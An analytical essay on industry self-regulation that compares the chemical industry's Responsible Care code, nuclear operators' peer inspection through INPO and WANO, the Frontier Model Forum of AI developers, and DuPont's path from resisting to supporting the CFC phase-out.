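To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

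Companies were more likely to join if they were large, concentrated on chemicals or had well-known names, which fits the idea that they were protecting a reputation. But companies that polluted more than usual for their type of business, and companies in the dirtier branches of the industry, were also more likely to join.

After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a method that controls for all lasting differences between companies, but that method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They found no benefit from membership with either method.

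The industry as a whole did become much cleaner, with toxicity-weighted emissions falling by nearly half over the decade. Without a comparison group, it would have been easy to credit the code for this decline. But after 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

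### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Two problems could produce these results. *Adverse selection* means that an arrangement attracts the participants its organizers least want. A dirty company has more to gain from a respectable label because it faces more protests and lawsuits. Suppose membership costs 2 units in dues and paperwork, and the label is worth 4 to a dirty company but only 1 to a clean one, which already has a good record to show. Only the dirty company joins. If the association enforced a clean-up that cost the dirty company another 5, it would stay out, and outsiders could begin to use the label to tell clean companies from dirty ones. The clean company would join once the label was worth more than 2 to it.

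*Moral hazard* means taking less care because somebody else now bears some of the consequences of carelessness. After an accident, a member could point to the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, so it would have less reason to spend money on preventing the next one, especially if nobody checked. A simple comparison of members with non-members does not separate this change in behaviour after joining from adverse selection, which concerns the kind of company that joins.

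Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, isolated the code's effect with *instrumental variables*, which are factors that change a company's chance of joining but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure forces a Dow plant in New Jersey to clean up. Joining Responsible Care is then cheaper for Dow because it has already done part of the work, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member. New Jersey politics gives Dow no direct reason to pollute less in Louisiana. If plants that became members for such reasons pollute differently from similar non-member plants, the code is the likely cause.

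This method works only for companies with several plants. To include single-plant companies, the two economists also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed, and the share of plants in its branch of the industry that took part.

The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the code. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. Membership also raised pollution intensity, which adjusts for plant size, by 15.1%.

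An earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, was less damning. Its main estimate was a small increase in the intensity of air pollution that could have been due to chance, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The gap between members and non-members shrank by at least three-quarters once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for who had joined, so most of it was due to adverse selection. No version of the study finds an average reduction in emissions, which is strong evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce them. The evidence for moral hazard is weaker because it depends more on the sample and the method.

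The instruments could also bias the estimate. If Dow used what it had learned in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana, the Louisiana plant would pollute less for a reason unrelated to the code. But in this example the error would make Responsible Care look more effective than it was, so it could not explain the increase in pollution.

Membership may also have reduced government scrutiny. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned visits from federal workplace-safety inspectors, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned visits are those not triggered by a plant's current performance. Inspectors would be right to spend their time elsewhere if members were safer, but otherwise members were receiving less scrutiny without having earned it.

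### Codes written to forestall a law

Companies may regulate themselves mainly because they fear that a government will otherwise regulate them. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett developed this idea in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens who want a stricter law must pay to organise and campaign for it. Companies can prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that campaigning is no longer worth the cost.

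Suppose a law would be worth 10 units to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 3. The public would gain a net 7 by campaigning, so to prevent a campaign, companies have to offer a voluntary clean-up worth slightly more than 7. Citizens are then slightly better off than if they had fought for the law, and companies gain because the clean-up costs them less than the law would. Maxwell and colleagues show that self-regulation can benefit both sides in this way once the cost of politics is included.

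The same arithmetic shows the bargain's limits. The air is dirtier than it would have been under the law. If campaigning costs 9 instead of 3, because the victims are scattered or poor, companies need to offer only slightly more than 1. The bargain also depends on the public knowing what it is getting. If a code seems to deliver 7 but delivers 2, citizens may call off a campaign that would have left them with 7. An unenforced code can therefore be worse for the public than no code, even if every member does a little more than before.

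Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on toxic releases in the United States. They found that companies reduced emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which they took as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. Such places may differ in other ways, such as how strictly officials enforce existing laws, but the result fits the theory. It also suggests that the threat of a law can change companies' behaviour when a code alone does not.

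Under Responsible Care, the industry's standing seems to have improved more than its emissions did. Barnett and King found that after the code came in, an accident at one company did less harm to other companies' share prices, particularly if the company that had the accident was a member. They had expected something like this, because an association can calm the public by opening plants to visitors and coordinating what companies tell journalists, whether or not the plants become cleaner. Fewer or milder accidents at members could also have reassured investors, so the share prices alone do not prove that the public was fooled.

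The code did not prevent new regulation for long. The federal workplace-safety agency issued a standard for preventing chemical disasters in 1992. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that by 2002 the association itself recognised that American regulation had caught up with the code. Nobody can say whether stricter laws would have come sooner without the code.

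### The case for the code

Supporters of Responsible Care argued that it needed time because it was a gradual change of culture, in which leading companies would persuade the others. Gunningham accepted that critics should not judge the first phase too harshly. The need for time is a fair objection to King and Lenox, whose data end only seven years after the code began. It is less convincing against Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, who followed plants for another five years. In an earlier version of their study, they found no significant reduction in any of the separate periods they examined, and some estimates showed members' air pollution intensity 7% to 9% higher than that of comparable plants.

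A better defence is that toxic emissions were the wrong thing to measure. The industry wrote the code after intense public anger about an accident, and a plant can become less likely to blow up without emitting less on an ordinary day. The same two economists studied accidents instead in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001.

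Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%. This estimate corrects for the kind of company that joined. Before the correction, members appeared to do worse here too, with 1.59 serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.12 at other companies.

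The direction of this result is more believable than its size. A second method, which matches each member plant with a similar non-member plant, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The main method also puts the reduction in accidents that involved dangerous processes or breaches related to the code at 5.75 per 100 plants, although these are a subset of all accidents and cannot have fallen by more than the total. Still, both methods show a reduction, and even the smaller one would have saved about $180 million a year.

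Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible reason why the code might prevent accidents but not pollution. Accidents are expensive for the company that has them, and much of the work of preventing them is managers paying attention. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and discuss it with other executives is more likely to pay attention. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and the company may get nothing back. The code seems to have helped companies act in their own interest, but not to have persuaded them to spend money for other people's benefit.

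Supporters could also point out that the association eventually brought in outside checks. It had little choice, because its members were not keeping their promise of openness. In 1992, a campaign group phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their safety and environmental policies. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaign group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information the code required. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor.

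Certification had no clear effect on accidents. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically significant difference. Serious accidents are rare, however, which makes a real improvement hard to detect. The paper's 2014 version, with a larger sample, contained only 150 accidents in 16 years. Its main estimate is consistent with anything from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more accidents a year per 100 plants, when members averaged 0.81, so certification could have halved accidents without the study detecting it.

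The same version also found no sign that membership itself reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010. Either the early benefit had faded or other companies had caught up.

Emissions happen every day, so any effect of auditing should be easier to detect in them than in accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants over the same years as the 2018 accident study and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions either. One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, so a company could have every required procedure in place and still emit as much as before.

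Government enforcement looks more effective in the 2014 accident study, where plants had fewer accidents after fines and repeated inspections. Enforcement may not explain the whole drop, because an accident often triggers an inspection, and a plant that has just had a rare accident is unlikely to have another soon. King and Lenox nevertheless concluded that a code probably needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. They contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's association, which was backed by a federal regulator that could shut plants down.

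## Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear association that King and Lenox cited as a contrast, sends inspectors into every commercial nuclear plant in the United States and grades what they find. But it has no legal authority over the utilities that own the plants, as Congress's auditor, the GAO, noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991). Its influence comes from the other utilities, an insurer and a federal regulator.

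### Why one accident threatened every plant

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission on the accident called for strict federal standards but also told the industry to set and police its own. In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral. The commercial industry hoped to learn from the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

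*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain what had changed. Officials said that before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, they saw utilities as hostages of each other, because a utility could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose them if a careless utility elsewhere had the next accident and the country turned against nuclear power.

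Chemical companies also shared a reputation after Bhopal, but most could expect to stay in business after another company's accident. A nuclear operator could lose permission to run a very expensive plant that had no other use, even if the accident happened at another operator's plant.

### From inspection to insurance premium

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

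An inspection team has about twenty people. A third of them work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on its report. It watches operators handle simulated emergencies and looks at maintenance, training and how the staff correct their own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because they encourage box-ticking. Visiting engineers take good ideas home, and INPO circulates other lessons without naming the plant.

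INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. In 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, a slightly larger share had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant receives a 4 must explain why on the spot. One chief executive said this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry" to concentrate on the weakest plant, and other executives may offer to lend it staff. Executives in the chemical industry also pressed one another at meetings, but they could judge each company only by the forms it had filled in about itself.

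A poor grade also costs money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage, decontamination and lost power at their own plants. NEIL reviews INPO's grades at least once a year and charges lower premiums to the sites with the best grades. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have to show NEIL equally good oversight and would probably put its coverage at risk. Members of a mutual insurer pay for one another's accidents, so they have a financial reason to want the weakest plants inspected.

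In the two-company game described earlier, a company gains 3 by racing against a careful rival and 2 by racing against a rival that also races. If racing raised a company's premium by more than 3, care would be the better choice in both cases, even in a single round. The insurer would need to know which company was racing, which it can learn through inspections. But NEIL's premiums reflect only losses at the plant, not the harm that a large accident would do to the utility's neighbours, and the federal Price-Anderson Act limits what operators must pay in an accident. Most of the externality remains, so somebody has to act for the public.

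The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO meets NRC officials four times a year and notifies them if it finds serious problems at a plant. INPO's standards exceed the legal minimum, according to GAO, so a plant can satisfy the NRC and still receive a poor grade from INPO.

### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's influence was less certain in its early years, as its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter for the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), then the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

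In December 1984, an INPO team found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the company's two top executives. Supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and plant managers thought headquarters might overrule them if they did. INPO returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers reacted defensively, so Pate wrote again, and in April 1986 he met Everett and Austin privately in Philadelphia. The NRC was also pressing the company, and in June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operators' errors. That October, INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

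On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In late 1986, the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to management and, when nothing improved, to the NRC. The oil spill commission later credited INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but the engineers' reports, described in Pate's letter, were a more direct cause.

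By then INPO had been warning the company for 27 months. The oil spill commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after receiving one. INPO had correctly diagnosed weak supervision, but Pate mentions no discovery of sleeping operators before the shutdown. Engineers who worked alongside the crews reported the problems, many of which occurred on the night shift, where a scheduled visit every year or two was unlikely to reveal them.

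The shutdown made delay expensive, costing the company about $250 million in repairs, replacement electricity and its share of a fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The $1.25 million fine was the largest in the NRC's history, but only about 0.5 percent of that sum. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported.

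The executives were slow to accept responsibility. They treated the problem as confined to operators at one plant and announced a reorganisation. INPO gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5 in September 1987. When its inspectors explained their findings the next month, Everett in effect asked why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. In December, the company at first refused to show INPO its internal investigation. Pate insisted, and his staff read witnesses' accounts of video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

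In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but apparently nobody at headquarters had. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's co-owners.

Austin left within weeks. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert dates his resignation to 3 February, after the letter became public, although the company called it a retirement. On 7 March, Everett announced that he would retire in April, but he stayed on the board, according to a press release that his successor, Paquette (1988), sent to the NRC. The company submitted a comprehensive reform plan on 8 April, after what the NRC described as "considerable prodding" by itself and other outsiders. The NRC approved a restart a year later.

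INPO's private warnings and the NRC's earlier fine had both failed. The company changed its leaders only when its reactors were earning nothing and its peers were blaming headquarters in a letter that outsiders could read. The case made INPO's later warnings harder to ignore, because every utility had seen what happened at Peach Bottom.

### The safety record and its many possible causes

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that Jim Ellis, INPO's chief executive in 2010, gave the oil spill commission. In the 1980s, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced. By 2010, Ellis said, the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns and produced about 91%. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of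 its earlier level.

The regulator's own counts support most of this. The NRC's *FY2005 Long-Term Industry Trend Results* reports an average of 0.80 automatic shutdowns per reactor in 1996, and its *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* reports 0.29 in 2008. At the later rate, a reactor would shut down automatically about once every three and a half years. Safety system failures fell from 2.89 per plant in 1996 to 0.96 in 2005. The NRC also reports that the number of significant events has averaged almost zero for more than 25 years.

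These figures can't show how much INPO contributed. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that stayed out, but every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO and answers to the NRC. The same accident led to both INPO's founding and stricter federal regulation. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's lobbying group, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit to the protest movements that opposed new plants and to the tougher enforcement that followed the accident.

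Profit is another possible cause. A reactor that produces 91% of its potential output instead of 63% sells 44% more electricity, so a utility had good reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns even without inspections. Chemical companies had a similar reason to prevent accidents. Shutdown counts are also a poor measure of protection against a very rare disaster, and a utility could spend heavily on that protection without ever seeing a return.

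The evidence for INPO is therefore mostly about how it works. Rees's interviews and the Peach Bottom letters show that executives responded to one another's judgement and that INPO found faults beyond breaches of the law. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reviews later work on nuclear insurance and reports that commentators have found INPO very effective. That view is reasonable, but nobody has measured how many accidents INPO prevented.

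### Whether candour needs secrecy

INPO does not publish its grades, so people who live near a plant cannot find out that it has received a 4. It also keeps its reports on safety incidents private. In a letter, a citizens' group called Retire Nine Mile One objected that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and removed the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed.

In 1984 another consumer group asked the NRC for copies of the incident reports that INPO had been giving the agency on condition that they stay confidential, and the group later went to court. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), INPO and the NRC argued that the reports were valuable because plant staff talked freely about their own and their colleagues' mistakes, and that staff would stop if the public could read what they said.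 The group replied that utilities already had to file public reports on many incidents, and that these were truthful as far as they went. It also doubted that workers feared the public more than their employers, who received INPO's reports anyway.

The judge thought that testimony could not settle in advance whether releasing the reports would reduce candour. He ruled that they could stay secret because INPO would otherwise stop sharing them voluntarily, and two bodies that had worked together would become wary of each other. In 1992 an appeals court also kept the reports private, by seven votes to four, on the broader ground that companies do not customarily publish such material, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains.

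There is a strong case for keeping a worker's account of a mistake secret, but a weaker one for a plant's overall grade, which need not reveal who said what. If grades were published, though, utilities would fight harder over each one and inspectors might become more lenient. Yet the Peach Bottom case suggests that secrecy can also protect executives who ignore criticism. GAO also found that the NRC had occasionally decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry privately. A sensible compromise would let INPO keep its interviews confidential while the NRC receives every grade and discloses any hazard that matters to the public.

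### Conditions that made peer inspection possible

With only 26 utilities, the chief executives could all meet in one room and know whose plant was hurting the others. The utilities shared a reputation, and they seldom competed for the same customers because most had long been regulated monopolies in their own territories. A utility therefore gained little when a distant plant got a bad grade, and it could teach that plant's engineers without losing much. Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that collective action by oil executives would raise more antitrust concerns than it does among regulated utilities, and that oil companies would worry about exposing their trade secrets. Nuclear plants were also easier to inspect because they used a small number of known designs at fixed sites.

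The fourth condition is a regulator that can close a plant. Without one, some electric utilities evidently regulated themselves poorly. The oil spill commission described how they opposed federal and state rules on toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the federal environmental agency stepped back. In 2008, an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

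It also helps if the inspecting body does not lobby. Ellis told the commission that INPO could not act as an advocate for nuclear power. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main association, both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. An industry representative complained that its standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". But INPO has not always kept out of disputes with the government. According to Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*, INPO accused NRC staff of intruding into the management of many plants.

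### WANO and Fukushima

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended peer inspection abroad, but with much less pressure on operators to act on the results. Operators founded it in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, and it now has about 130 members with 460 plants. WANO also sends engineers from one operator to review another, but no world regulator can close a plant that ignores them, and no single mutual insurer covers all the members.

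The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan belonged to the inspection group when a tsunami flooded the site in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. Within months, Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, which showed that an accident at one operator's plant could harm operators in other countries. Their shared interest in preventing accidents had not been enough to make the weakest plants safe.

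Fukushima is an imperfect test of WANO because the decisive faults were in the plant's design and flood defences, while WANO's reviews concentrated on daily operation. A stricter review of the same subjects might have missed the danger. Japan's regulator had also failed to require better protection, and WANO had no power to require it. Members later agreed to more frequent reviews that also covered design and emergency preparations. An association can fill gaps in its reviews this way, but operators who review one another may share false assumptions until an accident exposes them.

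### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 and promised to share good safety practices with one another, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

The Frontier Model Forum's main achievement so far is a voluntary agreement to share information, which all its members signed in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as the methods of particular attackers; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. This resembles how INPO privately circulates lessons from accidents. A developer that learns of a new attack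 can protect its own model, so members have a selfish reason to take part.

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Cooperating against a common rival may build trust among the American companies, but it makes an association that includes Chinese developers less likely.

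The Forum also publishes technical reports and policy briefs. In a May 2026 brief, it warned against confusing voluntary information-sharing with incident reporting, which is a formal notification (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The Forum lists a fund for safety research in its 2026 programme, along with working groups on biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, security and safety frameworks. Nothing in the programme allows it to inspect, rate or penalise a member. The Forum therefore performs one of INPO's functions, but not those that put pressure on a careless company.

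Frontier developers clearly meet the first of the nuclear industry's conditions, since there are few enough of them to gather in one room. They meet the second in part, because a disaster at one developer could turn the public against all of them, but a smaller failure might only send that developer's customers to a competitor.

AI developers do not meet the other two conditions. The leading developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a rival's engineer on an inspection team could learn commercial secrets as well as safety lessons. If a poor grade such as a 4 leaked, competitors could use it to win customers. Assessors from outside the industry, such as embedded evaluators, could solve part of this problem, but they would need to know as much as the engineers they were checking. INPO gets that expertise by borrowing staff and matching the nuclear industry's pay. American developers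 also do not need a licence to train a model, so no agency can revoke one after a bad inspection.

Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual like NEIL, to cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper and works for a company that insures AI, does not expect the market to create such an insurer unaided. He wants a law that requires developers to buy this cover and bars each of them from using an insurer that it alone owns to meet the requirement. If its policies also covered harm to the public, the insurer would then have a reason to inspect every developer and could charge careless ones more.

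## Ozone-depleting chemicals and DNA synthesis: companies acting before and beside the law

When scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) might destroy the ozone layer, no agency could shut a CFC plant the way the NRC could shut a reactor. Thirty years later, hardly any law covered the companies that made DNA to order, although their products could help someone rebuild a virus. In both industries, a few large suppliers held most of the market, so they could have removed much of the danger themselves. The largest CFC producer resisted limits for twelve years and then helped bring about a worldwide ban. The leading DNA companies began checking their orders early, and several now want a law requiring their competitors to do the same.

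### DuPont's resistance

Researchers at General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s as a cheap, non-toxic coolant for refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, to blow foam and to clean electronics. DuPont sold them as Freon. By the mid-1970s, it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the company's strategy.

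In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and CFCs from spray cans used in one country thin it for people everywhere.

DuPont voluntarily promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. The promise let DuPont decide which research was credible. Meanwhile, the company asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and a spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

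In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans. Other consumer brands followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then phased out most of the remaining use in sprays. European governments declined to do the same, so their producers kept that market. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the global market. These producers also had partly idle factories and could not raise prices faster than inflation for more than a decade. DuPont had learned that regulation in one country could put it at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

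When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped found a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The pressure soon eased anyway, because new scientific reports predicted much less ozone loss and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes. Its scientists had already identified several, but Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that they "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". A company that switched alone would have lost its customers to competitors that kept selling CFCs.

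### From a cap to a phase-out

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran atmospheric models using the industry's new forecasts of rising CFC output. Almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. That September, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, endorsed international limits, and DuPont then did the same.

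Because demand was growing by several per cent a year, even a cap on production meant that supplies would run short, which gave every refrigerator maker a reason to start planning for alternatives. Maxwell and Briscoe note that a cap could also have propped up the price of a poorly performing product. An outsider in 1986 would have had trouble telling whether the motive was to encourage substitutes or to support the price.

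The EPA and environmental groups wanted a complete phase-out of CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. In 1987 the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", as quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile history by the campaign group Greenpeace. That September, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty requiring industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

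On 4 March 1988 Heckert turned down a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists on which McFarland was the only member from industry, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%. Later that month DuPont announced that it would phase out production entirely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* noted that the company's letter to the senators gave no end date. Substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away.

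So the announcement did not oblige DuPont to do much at first. It mattered more as evidence, because governments that wanted to ban CFCs had no good way of knowing whether the industry could replace them, and the largest producer had now conceded that it could. In London in 1990, the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 agreement only a partial solution and gives much of the credit for the later tightening to business, including the companies that used CFCs as well as those that made them.

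### Science, law and profit

DuPont says it followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The timing fits this explanation, since nothing else changed between Heckert's refusal and his reversal except the panel's report. The explanation works less well for 1986, when scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine had caused the Antarctic hole. Steed and McFarland's modelling did matter that year, but it used methods similar to those in a published 1985 report that European producers could also have read.

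A second explanation is the threat of an American law. *Clean Air Warrior*, an interview published by the environmental group NRDC, describes how the group sued the EPA for failing to act on its 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. In a settlement, the agency promised to decide on domestic limits by 1986. NRDC naturally gives its lawsuit a large role, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, also report that Steed and the Alliance's director thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. After the experience with spray cans, DuPont had good reason to prefer a treaty that also bound its rivals.

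The third is profit. CFCs had become a cheap bulk chemical that earned little. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few companies could make them, because each needed difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. A DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* said the industry makes "money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". By 1991 DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out it had once opposed.

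Profit alone cannot explain why DuPont acted when it did. The substitutes would have been just as lucrative under a treaty in 1981, but DuPont was cutting its research that year, when a company planning to profit from them would have been funding it. DuPont's expectations also proved too optimistic. Electronics firms, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, which also damage ozone, though less.

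European producers had access to the same science as DuPont and, in Maxwell and Briscoe's judgement, the same long-term interest in substitutes, but they faced no comparable threat of law at home. They suspected that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough, and they accepted limits only reluctantly, at levels that left room for growth. This suggests that the threat of an American law best explains DuPont's change of position in 1986. The new measurements then explain the speed of its 1988 decision, and the prospect of profit explains why neither step met much resistance inside the company. The comparison is imperfect because European producers also had more to lose from their spray-can business.

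### Removing the gain from staying out

A treaty among only the producers of CFCs would have let other countries free-ride. If most countries gave up CFCs, a country outside the treaty could keep using the cheaper chemicals and attract factories that wanted them. The Montreal Protocol addressed this in two ways.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990. A few years later, members also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and buying their refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. The aim, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, was to keep production from moving to countries that had not signed. Poorer countries argued that they had not caused the problem, since industrial countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. The protocol gave them extra time, generally ten years, and from 1990 a Multilateral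 Fund helped pay for their conversion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the trade ban and the fund may both have been necessary. Suppose that switching to substitutes costs a country 3 units, and that its own effect on the ozone layer is too small to influence its decision. A trade ban that costs it 2 in lost exports is not enough on its own to make it join, because joining costs 3. A fund that covers 2 of the 3 is not enough on its own either, because joining still costs 1 and staying out costs nothing. With both measures, joining costs 1 and staying out costs 2, so the country joins.

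The trade ban works only if the country's customers are members. If half of them are outside the treaty, the country loses 1 instead of 2 from the ban and no longer has a clear reason to join. The first members therefore take a risk, like the first hunter to go after the stag. The treaty limited this risk by coming into force only once at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

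No association of chemical companies could have done this. DuPont could refuse to sell CFCs, but it could not stop a shipload of refrigerators at a port or tax people to pay for a new factory in India. Companies did influence the treaty's terms, and Maxwell and Briscoe describe the result as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The treaty did not require companies to license their new technology to poorer countries, so smaller producers there had little chance in the new markets. Each of the large companies also planned to specialise in particular substitutes, which limited competition between them.

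### A breach seen from the air

The treaty faced a serious breach in the 2010s. Manufacturers had used one of the banned chemicals, CFC-11, to blow insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so the amount in the air should have fallen a little faster each year as less leaked from old foam and equipment. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline had slowed. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres suggested a new source in the north, probably in eastern Asia.

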